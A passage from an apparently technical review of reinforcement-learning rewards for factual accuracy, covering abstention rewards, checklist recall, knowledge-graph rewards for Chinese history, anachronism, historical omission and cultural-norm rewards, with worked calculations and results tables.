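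In biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On short questions, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA and 27.5% of GPQA, which lowered the share of correct answers from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the prompt told it to guess, the model was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

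These results support Binary RAR over plain precision, but they don't show that it is better than the full reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The VeriScore baseline rewards the share of supported claims without a relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that this version produces less useful answers. In the Binary RAR experiments, training also stopped when the score on any of the ten general tests fell by more than 10%, which helped to preserve those skills.

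It is also unclear which feature of Binary RAR helps most. Converting the VeriScore result to 1 or 0 with a cut-off at 0.5 still lowered the quality of general answers. But that cut-off lets an answer pass with nearly half of its claims unsupported, so the test is weak evidence about how a strict all-or-nothing rule applied to separate claims would perform. Replacing the verifier's yes-or-no verdict with a rating from 0 to 10 also did worse, because the policy learned which style the verifier rated highly.

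### Recall limited to what the model knows

A detail term counts the supported claims in an answer, regardless of which facts the answer should contain. A recall term compares the answer with a list of facts it should contain. If the list came from an encyclopedia, it would include many facts that the model never learned, and rewarding the model for stating them would encourage guessing. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by building the list from facts the model can already state correctly. They call their framework KLCF.

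Before any fine-tuning, the researchers sample eight answers to each prompt from the base model. One program extracts the claims, and another checks each against ten retrieved Wikipedia documents. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist for that prompt. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model that estimates whether a claim is true. Fine-tuning then needs no further searches.

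Suppose the checklist for the Great Fire has ten facts, and an answer states five of them correctly, contradicts one and omits four. Recall is 5/10 = 0.5. Precision within the checklist is 5/6, about 0.83, because it ignores the omitted facts. The small reward model also scores every claim in the answer, including those outside the checklist. If the average of those scores is 0.8, the factual part of the reward with the team's preferred weights is

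0.25 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.83 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.73

The full reward adds a learned preference score with a weight of 0.1, a length penalty and a check of the format.

Li and colleagues varied the weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. The results below are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. The exception is the last column, which gives the share of LongFact answers that a judge preferred to the base model's. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1.

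| Factual reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to base (LongFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved recall, as expected from the argument about short answers. The checklist alone did not reduce the share of false claims. Combining the two raised precision by almost 12 points without lowering recall. The high preference rates are less impressive than they look because the base model had not been trained to follow instructions. When training started from an instruction-tuned version of the same model, KLCF raised precision on LongWiki only from 0.548 to 0.580, but it raised recall from 0.548 to 0.708.

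The method also computes rewards faster than FActScore, taking 127 seconds per training step instead of 1,056. Preparing the checklists and the reward model took 20 hours, but the time saved would make up for this after about 78 steps.

The checklist limits what the policy can learn, because a true fact earns no recall credit unless it appeared in one of the eight sampled answers. If the model has learned almost nothing about a minor official, his checklist will be nearly empty, and the small reward model will have little information for scoring claims about him. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want to train the model to express facts it has already learned, not to teach it new ones. The base model may also have learned errors, a separate risk that they reduce by checking the claims against Wikipedia.

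### Paying for "I don't know"

In a long answer, a model can abstain by leaving out a claim. A short question usually allows only an answer or a refusal, so the reward for refusing matters more. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for refusing with a check of the model's reasoning. A correct final answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The reward also includes the share of claims in the reasoning that retrieved passages support, and 1 or −1 for the format. Li and Ng score reasoning similarly, but they check whole sentences instead of splitting the reasoning into smaller claims.

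If a response is correctly formatted and three quarters of its reasoning is supported, the reward is 3.75 for a right answer, 2.75 for a refusal and 0.75 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds.

Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for most models. Removing parts of the reward showed which parts produced the improvement.

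| Reward | Wrong | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Format and reasoning check | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| All three, refusal earns −1 | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

In every version, the model answered only three to six of the 300 questions correctly. Wrong answers fell because it refused more often, and this drop disappeared when refusing earned −1. Checking the reasoning had little effect on SimpleQA. On a similar Chinese test set, adding this check to the other two rewards raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. When used without the final-answer reward, it raised accuracy on GPQA, a reasoning test, from 39.4% to 47.5%. These results come from single runs on small test sets, so the smaller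 differences may be noise.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, score only the final answer, by comparing it with a known correct one. A correct answer gets 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. They compared this with a reward that gives abstentions −1 as well. Under that reward, if a GRPO group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, every reward is equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. The three-way reward gives the abstentions in that group a positive advantage.

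They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. On average, the original model answered 37.7% of the questions correctly and 54.1% wrongly. Training with the two-way reward changed these figures to 52.2% and 47.7%, with almost no abstentions. The three-way reward gave 44.4% correct and 18.8% wrong, which is 7.8 points fewer correct answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones than with the two-way reward. Training did not harm arithmetic, as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 83.0% to 84.6%.

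The team also tried other rewards for abstaining on CRAG. With a reward of −0.5, the policy got 57.7% of questions right and 26.9% wrong. With 0, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and with 0.5, it got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best because it gives the highest share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That measure also scores abstentions as 0, which favours the reward that matches it. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, the policy trained with 0.5 would score highest, at 51.6 against 49.2 for the policy trained with 0. The best reward therefore depends on how useful an abstention is to the reader.

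### When the policy learns to abstain too much

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the three-way reward can make a policy abstain on almost everything, which they call the abstention trap. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, and each such group reinforces abstaining. Once the policy abstains every time, learning stops.

A correct answer in the group doesn't always prevent this. Suppose a group has one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The three-way rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25. The advantages are then about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training makes the abstention more likely even though the model can answer the question. This happens whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

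KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group. An abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one answer is correct, and 1 if none is. In the example, the advantages become +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Wei and colleagues had tried a related idea, marking a question as unknown if 256 samples from the original model contained no correct answer, but it did not improve their three-way reward. Those labels stay fixed while the policy changes, whereas KARL checks each new group for a correct answer.

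Training has two stages. In the first, while the policy is still learning to recall stored facts, some questions use a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. The rest use the group-dependent reward, which applies to all questions in the second stage. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that also supplied the training questions.

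| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 if correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Compared with the three-way reward, KARL raised the share of correct answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 5.2 points. That is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the value of a correct one. The tradeoff was better on a set of biomedical questions that the policy had not trained on, where correct answers rose by 18.7 points and wrong ones by 5.5.

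KARL's test of what the model knows can count lucky guesses as knowledge. If a question has two possible answers, such as "Did the abbot outlive the king?", eight blind guesses include the right one 99.6% of the time, so the reward would almost always penalize abstaining. Questions that ask for a name or a date are much less affected.

### What happened when another team re-ran both designs

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with the VeriScore reward and with Binary RAR, then compared these rewards with their own method, calibration-aware generation, which uses claim checks to prepare training examples rather than to compute rewards. VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning, and a program marks the step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. The model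 learns by imitation to write the reasoning, the marks and the more cautious answer, and at test time it produces all three without a search.

Each score below is an F1 score averaged over five tests of long answers. This F1 score combines precision with a capped count of supported claims, so higher is better.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware imitation |
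|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards improved Llama-3.1-8B by more than six points, but neither helped the two smaller Qwen3 models. Results under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier result for Binary RAR on Qwen3-8B. If the policy had removed most of its false claims and kept the true ones, its F1 score should have risen clearly, but on biographies it was 39.9 before training and 40.1 after.

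The two teams used different training prompts, evidence and verifiers, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Luo and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and that method used training answers written with help from GPT-5. Their results still suggest that the gains from either reward depend on more than its formula. A method that rewarded outright refusal did far worse on long answers, scoring 30.2 on Qwen3-8B, because refusing a whole question also discards claims the model could have stated correctly.

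The models in all these experiments are openly available and have at most 32 billion parameters. Some of the research comes from large developers. Meta's researchers worked on both *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and *TruthRL*, and KLCF comes from Baidu. A company that publishes a reward may not use it to train its own chatbots, so these papers are evidence about the methods but not about commercial practice.

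## Fact-based rewards for historical text

For much of history, a search finds few pages that a verifier could use. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, tested 18 language models on 400 questions about the imperial examinations, which selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. Telling the models to answer as a historian worked better than giving them retrieved documents. The seven closed models averaged 23.1 out of 100 with the historian prompt and 20.2 with the documents. The researchers attribute the weaker result to a severe shortage of good ancient sources in the search collections. A verifier that searched the same collections would have the same problem. The alternative is to check answers against a record that experts have approved in advance.

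### The knowledge-graph reward in Kongzi

In *Kongzi*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such a record to train a model for Chinese history, in versions with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each version first on more historical text, then on examples of good answers, including worked reasoning, and finally with 117 steps of reinforcement learning.

The factual part of the reward uses a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are people, places and dates and whose labelled arrows are the relations between them. The trainer computes it in four steps:

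1. Extract the people, places, dates and relations from the policy's answer.
2. Join them into a graph.
3. Turn the graph into a vector (an embedding).
4. Compare this vector with the vector of a reference graph that experts have checked.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. For vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The full reward is composite, a weighted sum of this similarity and three scores for the logic of the reasoning, the format and the avoidance of repetition. It is also grounded, because it includes the graph comparison.

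### One reversed relation

Suppose the reference graph for a question about the Norman Conquest contains four statements:

- William → defeated → Harold
- William → invaded → England
- Harold → ruled → England
- Harold → died in → 1066

An answer could contain three correct facts and the false claim that Harold defeated William. Whether cosine similarity detects the error depends on how the vector represents the graph.

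One simple method gives each name, date and relation its own coordinate and counts how often it occurs. Both graphs contain Harold three times, William and England twice, and everything else once. The two vectors are identical, so the false answer scores 1. Another method gives each whole statement its own coordinate, including the direction of the arrow. The false answer shares three of its four statements with the reference, so it scores 3/(√4 · √4) = 0.75.

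| Answer | Counting separate parts | Counting whole statements |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 1 | 1 |
| Harold defeats William | 1 | 0.75 |
| Harold dies in 1067 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Leaves out Harold's death | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Adds that William was crowned at Westminster Abbey (true) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Adds that William slept in a Pevensey windmill (invented) | 0.95 | 0.89 |

When the parts of each statement are counted separately, the answer that reverses the battle's outcome scores higher than a correct answer that leaves out Harold's death, so training would reinforce the wrong answer. Counting whole statements solves this problem, but both methods lower the score equally for adding the coronation or the windmill, because neither is in the reference.

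Learned embeddings can fall between the two methods. If the vectors for the correct and reversed statements have a similarity of 0.9, and those for unrelated statements have a similarity of 0, the false answer scores 3.9/4 = 0.975. GRPO can still use this small difference when all else is equal, but the other parts of the reward also vary. Suppose the graph score has a weight of 0.5 and the logic score 0.3. Reversing the battle then lowers the reward by 0.0125, while a logic score that is higher by 0.05 raises it by 0.015. A trainer could check for this weakness in advance by reversing relations in the reference graphs and measuring how far the score falls.

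The result also depends on which record the experts use. One of Kongzi's test questions is which of the warlord Cao Cao's generals pursued Zhao Yun as he rescued his lord's infant son in 208. The official history of the period doesn't name anyone who personally chased him, but he fights Zhang He in the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. A graph based on the novel would penalize an answer that follows the history. Expert material can also contain errors. An example prompt in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* gives 1749 as the 46th year of the Qianlong reign, which was actually 1781.

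### What Kongzi's results can show

Three language models rated the answers for historical accuracy, thinking, overall answer quality, logical reasoning and problem solving. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Historical accuracy, before → after | Change | Average change in the other four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.97 → 58.45 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
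| Gemini-2.5 | 68.39 → 80.45 | +12.1 | +9.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 46.59 → 56.36 | +9.8 | +6.1 |

(The paper's tables call the second judge Gemini-2.5, but its text names Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.)

All three judges rated the trained model as more accurate, but they also rated it higher on nearly everything else. GPT-4o's accuracy rating rose by the same amount as the average of its other ratings. The other two judges' accuracy ratings rose by about three or four points more than their other ratings, which could mean the graph score had an effect of its own. The evidence from the smaller model is mixed. Its accuracy rating from GPT-4o rose by 19.5 points, more than twice the average for the other qualities, but its accuracy rating from Gemini rose slightly less than that average.

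Accuracy on the Chinese-history part of CMMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 87.56% to 90.37%, so the 7-billion-parameter model made about 23% fewer mistakes. This result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but choosing among given answers is a different task from writing an account, and the exam doesn't measure how many details a model invents. The judges also rated Kongzi the most historically accurate of the models compared, although several others did better on the exam, so the ratings may partly reflect how Kongzi presents its answers.

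The main limitation is that Yang and colleagues compare the final model only with the model before reinforcement learning, a stage that added the graph, logic, format and repetition scores all at once. Clearer reasoning or less repetition could have raised the ratings even if the graph score contributed nothing. A second run without the graph score would help separate these effects, and a run with a surface-scored reward would show whether checking facts works better than rewarding good prose. The paper also reports no significance tests, so some smaller differences may be noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that an accurate reward reduces fabrication in general.

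### Anachronism

William's windmill is wrong for another reason: the earliest firm records of English windmills date from the late twelfth century. Matching names can't catch this kind of error, because William and Pevensey are both real. Another of Kongzi's test questions is why Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty, killed Zhang Liang, who had helped found the Han dynasty more than 1,500 years earlier. A reward could penalize answers that accept the premise if its graph included both men's dates and a rule that killer and victim must have been alive at the same time. Such rules are harder to write for attitudes and assumptions.

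Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested how well models could imitate books published between 1905 and 1914. They trained a small model to estimate a passage's date of publication, then compared its estimates for real and generated passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. When GPT-4o continued a passage from the period, the divergence was 0.310, and giving it 20 examples did not help (0.350). Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations lowered the divergence to 0.002. By this measure, the fine-tuned model was closer to the real books than GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 (0.006).

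Expert readers could still tell real historical passages from generated ones. The team chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. One was an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, a disease that writers then often blamed on a fungus instead of poor nutrition. Another, from 1913, imagined a colourful sunrise on the Moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The team wrote questions that these passages could answer and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, keeping the test pairs out of training. Readers tried to pick the real passage from four unlabelled answers. They chose the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the original GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

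These models learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward for period style would do. But it does show that the date estimator would make a weak reward, because a policy could score almost perfectly on it while expert readers still noticed that something was wrong. Human ratings would not be an easy replacement either. In another test, three experts judged whether individual answers were plausible for 1914. They agreed 79.4% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance, and they often had to do extra research to decide.

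Being faithful to a period can also conflict with being factual. An answer in the voice of 1914 that blames beri-beri on a fungus may be faithful to its period but is wrong about the disease. Checking it against modern evidence would penalize it, but checking against an encyclopedia of the time would penalize the correct explanation. The designer must therefore decide whether the policy should write about the past or write as people did at the time.

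Training a model from scratch on old text is one way to keep later ideas out. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from the scanned books, but acknowledge some later material may remain. Another team's model could correctly name the American president in 1936 despite a 1930 cutoff.

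Fine-tuning can also reintroduce modern ideas, because present-day people or models usually write the example answers. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted an example answer only if every word came from a single pre-1913 passage or a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and any numbers came from the passage. They used this rule to filter examples for imitation, but a trainer could also require it for a reward. Given a passage about Hastings, the rule would reject the windmill unless the passage mentioned one. But it would accept "Harold defeated William", because all three words could come from a correct account of the battle.

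To test the cutoff, the team measured how predictable descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 were to the models. Events after the cutoff were less predictable to models trained on old text, while predictability changed little over time for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model. Low predictability could therefore help to flag later ideas in an answer, but it wouldn't reliably identify invented history, which can be as fluent as the Classical Chinese chronicle of flying boats. Training only on old text also makes models less capable. TypewriterLM correctly answered 43.3% of the school science questions in ARC-Easy, compared with 77.4% for the modern Qwen3-4B.

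Words can also change meaning while staying in use. Gao and colleagues examined answers about the imperial examinations and found that most models failed to distinguish what the same concept meant in different periods. A graph with one node for each term would have the same weakness, because an answer would get credit for using the right term even if it used the term in a later sense.

### Omission and understated severity

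An answer can also mislead without stating anything false. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist account based on distortions that governments or political movements had promoted. Five models then wrote about the events in 11 formats, including textbook chapters, museum labels and social media posts. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each text was closer to the factual account. The share of texts not judged closer to it ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B.

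Few of the failing texts presented the revisionist account as the truth (0.8% to 4.2%, depending on the model). More often, they mentioned the event but removed or softened its worst facts. This accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, or about 6% of all its texts. The researchers' examples include calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" and a state-caused famine "agricultural difficulties". Grok-3-mini more often treated the two accounts as equally valid.

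Many claim checks would pass these softened texts. If a genocide did displace people, a sentence about displacement is true, so it has perfect precision and no contradictions to find. Training might even encourage such wording, since the pressure that turned "landed in Florida" into "returned to Earth" in Roit and colleagues' summaries could turn "killed" into "affected" in a history of a massacre.

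Comparing whole graphs penalizes omissions, but it may not penalize the important ones enough. For example, the collection by Ortu and colleagues includes the Kyshtym disaster, an accident in the Soviet Union. A reference graph for it might state that a waste tank exploded, that this happened in 1957, that radiation contaminated villages and that officials concealed the disaster. If every statement has its own coordinate and the same weight, an account that leaves out any one of them scores 0.87, whether the missing statement is the contamination or the date.

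If the contamination has a weight of 3 and the other statements have a weight of 1, the reference vector is (3, 1, 1, 1). Leaving out the contamination then lowers the score to 3/(√12 · √3) = 0.50, while leaving out the date lowers it only to 0.96. Historians would have to choose these weights, which would do little to stop euphemism if the embedding gave "contaminated" and "affected" nearly the same vector.

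The failure rate also varied with the format and the instructions. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the highest rates, while fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters had the lowest. When the prompt explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the rate rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. A reward for following instructions could reinforce this compliance, so it would need to be combined with a check against the historical record.

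Ortu and colleagues also conclude that models rarely fabricate historical claims completely in response to neutral prompts. Their ratings don't support this, because the scale measures agreement with the revisionist account and has no category for events that appear in neither account. In one of their own examples, a model asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957 described an event found in neither account, a dam that burst on 24 August and killed hundreds of people. No professional historians took part in the study, so experts might dispute some of the reference accounts. In a check of 30 texts, the judges' majority verdict agreed with that of five human raters 86.2% of the time.

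### Criteria written by historians

The benchmark by Gao and colleagues suggests another kind of grounded reward. Historians used 125 works of scholarship and primary sources to write reference answers and 10,891 scoring criteria, an average of 27 per question. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula combines the results:

score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available)

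An answer that earns 6 of 20 points but loses 2 for an invented fact would score 0.2. Because the criteria carry different weights, a central fact can count for more than a minor one. In GRPO, however, the minimum score of zero would cause a problem if penalties equaled or exceeded the points earned in every answer in a group. All the answers would then score zero, and the policy would learn nothing about which was least bad.

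The researchers used these criteria only to test models, but their results also show how poorly surface scores can measure historical quality. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B had almost the same BERTScore (72.7 and 72.5), but scored 2.7 and 28.1 out of 100 on the historians' criteria. Across the 17 models with usable results, the correlation with the historians' criteria was about −0.2 for BLEU, 0.4 for BERTScore and 0.7 for ROUGE. The ROUGE result fits the earlier evidence that overlap with a good reference is partly informative. But these correlations are based on each model's average score, so they don't show how well a metric can rank several answers by the same model to the same question, as a training reward must.

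Models also did much better on style than on facts. Except for one model that failed most of the tasks, they met at least 86% of the criteria for classical writing but no more than 26% of those for organising facts. Part of the gap may come from differences in task difficulty, because the style criteria applied to essays written in the manner of an examination candidate, while the factual criteria applied to answers to history questions. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, and its decisions had an average correlation of 0.77 with those of historians. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also among the models tested, so the judge could have favoured its own answers.

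### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on historical text with a surface-scored reward in one run and a grounded reward in another, although a small or recent study may exist. Kongzi has a grounded reward but no surface-only run. *HARPO* includes a run that rewards only writing quality, but its reward model was trained on summaries, question answering and creative writing. The experiments with BLEU and a preference model tested policies on questions from a history forum, but neither reward checked claims against evidence.

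The closest evidence comes from the Binary RAR experiments, in which evidence-checking rewards did better than a quality judge on biographies and general questions. The difference would probably be similar for well-documented history, but the result is harder to predict for subjects with few accessible sources.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same historical prompts with different rewards. One run would use only a quality judge, another only the graph comparison and a third both. Two more runs would use Kongzi's full reward with and without the graph score. Historians would then count invented claims, reversed relations, anachronisms and missing central facts separately, without knowing which copy had written each answer. A single accuracy rating could hide that one kind of error had become rarer and another more common.

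The test would also need more answers than many existing tests. If one policy invented something in 50% of its answers and another in 40%, the test would need about 390 answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. The prompts should include minor officials and local events as well as famous rulers, because the effects may differ.

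## Cultural context as part of the reward

A reward that takes culture into account can score whether claims about a culture are true, such as what a rite involves or when it began, or whether an answer fits the culture's norms of proper behaviour. Suppose a user asks what to do with a farewell present from colleagues in Germany. The model advises opening it in front of them and adds that Germans have opened presents in company since a royal decree of 1740. The advice may or may not suit the occasion, but the decree is invented. A score for norms could rate the answer highly with or without the decree, so only a score for facts bears directly on fabrication.

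### Cultural precision and recall

In *CulFiT* (2025), Feng, Gao and colleagues built a factual score for answers to open-ended questions about customs. A language model combined short statements from existing cultural datasets into paragraphs, then used these to write questions and reference answers. The model being trained answered the same questions, and the first model split its answers and the reference answers into single claims, called knowledge units.

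Suppose the answer has m units and the reference has n. Let pᵢ be 1 if the answer's i-th unit matches any reference unit and 0 otherwise. Let rⱼ be 1 if the reference's j-th unit matches any answer unit and 0 otherwise. Then:

cultural precision P = (1/m) · Σᵢ pᵢ

cultural recall R = (1/n) · Σⱼ rⱼ

Cultural F1 combines the two in the same way as ROUGE-L, as 2PR/(P + R).

If a reference makes five claims about eggs in Chinese culture and an answer makes four, three of which match, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Each answer also has to name the culture, the topic and the main language, which are easy to get right. If these three details count as claims too, they raise precision to 6/7, or 0.86, without any new claim about eggs.

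Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on critiques of its own mistakes. They then used cultural F1 to select preference pairs for DPO, keeping answers that scored below 0.7 so that the better and worse answers differed clearly. The table shows precision and recall as percentages on their test of 1,104 questions in 23 languages.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 / 69.0 | 67.0 / 68.8 |
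| Supervised stage only | 74.1 / 69.8 | 71.0 / 66.6 |
| Supervised stage, then DPO with cultural F1 | 74.7 / 71.2 | 72.2 / 67.6 |

Most of the gain in precision came from the supervised stage. DPO with cultural F1 added only 0.7 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. The paper reports a larger improvement in Llama's F1, from 70.8 to 72.9, but seems to have calculated the two figures differently. Applying the F1 formula to the average precision and recall gives 71.9 and 72.9.

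Cultural precision also differs from the share of true claims. In one of the paper's examples, the matcher rejects the claim that basketball is gaining popularity in Afghanistan because it isn't in the reference. The same reference contains the false claim that Afghanistan's football team qualified for the 2014 World Cup, so an answer that repeated this error would earn credit. In another example, the matcher pairs the claim that learning centres aim to improve literacy, "particularly women and children", with a unit about low literacy rates, although no reference unit includes women or children.

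The score can also penalise caution. One question was how research findings show that kinship influences altruism in France. The untrained Llama model's answer, that little research focused on France, got an F1 of 0.31. The trained model's answer, that research in France supports the theory, got 0.89. Feng and colleagues consider the first answer vague and count its disappearance as an improvement. But if there is little evidence about France, this reward trains the model to replace an accurate answer with an unsupported claim.

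### A reward for questions about Chinese heritage

Intangible cultural heritage includes crafts, performing arts and rituals. In *Fusing Bidirectional Chains of Thought and Reward Mechanisms* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about this heritage in China. For each question, the policy writes its reasoning, a reversed question that starts from the answer, reasoning for the reversed question, and a final answer. The reward is

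r = λ₁ · format + λ₂ · overlap + λ₃ · keywords

where the λs are weights. The overlap score adds up ROUGE-L scores, which use the longest common subsequence, with a weight of 0.4 for the final answer and 0.2 for each of the other parts. The keyword score gives 0.25 for each expected name, date or term, up to a maximum of 1.5. The reward is therefore partly a surface score. The keywords bring in some facts from the reference, but matching them doesn't check how people, places and dates are related, a weakness that a graph comparison like Kongzi's can also have.

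In an example from the paper, the policy wrote eight answers about the history of Tianfuhao, a Beijing shop known for its soy-braised meat. The highest-scoring answer dated the shop to the third year of the Qianlong reign (1738) and scored 2.751. Another dated it to the fifty-ninth year (1794), put it in a different part of the city, and scored 1.793. Based on all eight published scores, the GRPO advantages of these two answers are about +2.02 and −0.08, so training would barely discourage the conflicting answer. The paper's introduction says that reasoning that reaches the wrong dynasty gets no reward, but the published formula has no such rule.

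Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on 101 questions.

| Training | Correct answers | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 20.9 |
| Two-way reasoning examples, no reward | 55 | 21.5 |
| Reward, no two-way reasoning examples | 44 | 20.8 |
| Both | 66 | 26.7 |

The reward helped only in combination with the reasoning examples. Without them, even ROUGE-L, which was part of the reward, did not rise, so the policy apparently learned little from the reward. Adding the reward to the reasoning examples produced 11 more correct answers. On a test this small, some of that difference could be chance, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the keyword score from that of the overlap score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward works better for factual questions with clear answers than for questions with several valid interpretations.

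### Rewards for following norms

In *CultureRL* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues took norms from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and work. They kept 62 questions on which the most common answers differed between countries, then turned each country's most common answer into a statement. One statement for Turkey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time.

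The researchers grouped the survey questions into eight topics. For each training question, a program finds the closest topic and retrieves the target country's statements. GPT-4o-mini then compares the policy's answer with them. An answer earns +1 if it supports at least one statement and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 500 questions for each of nine countries. The average similarity between the model's survey answers and each country's rose from 72.5 to 82.8, where 100 means identical distributions, compared with 79.5 after supervised fine-tuning. However, the norms used in the reward came from the same survey. On a separate content-moderation test, which included detecting hate speech, the average F1 score rose from 41.2 to 48.2. GPT-4o, given the survey statements, also compared open-ended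 answers and rated the GRPO-trained model higher than the supervised one for most countries.

Rewarding the majority view can penalize views held by a large minority. If 55% of a country's people agree with a statement and 45% disagree, an answer that expresses the minority view still receives −1. The reward can also discourage balanced answers, which receive nothing if the judge treats them as evasive. Asked whether people who have cut off their family should still pay for their relatives' care, the policy trained for Iraq answered yes and appealed to Iraqi values, while the supervised model began to set out considerations. Such a reward could encourage sweeping claims about what a people believes. These claims are especially risky in history, because a survey from 2017–2020 provides little evidence of attitudes in 1750.

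*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a dedicated 4-billion-parameter reward model for norms. The researchers collected 1,636 norms from three existing datasets and used language models to write social scenarios in which a norm matters but isn't stated. Several models proposed actions for these scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was shown the norm, rated each action from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained the reward model on pairs of actions with different ratings, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

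During policy training, the reward model reads the culture, scenario, question and answer, but not the norm, so it has to rely on what it learned. An optional second score does use the norm. A classifier reads the norm, the answer and the policy's stated reasons, then estimates the probability p that the response is grounded in the norm. The total reward is

r + λ · p

where r is the reward model's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that justified its advice with an invented custom could lose some of the second term, although the classifier checks for the relevant norm and not for the truth of every claim.

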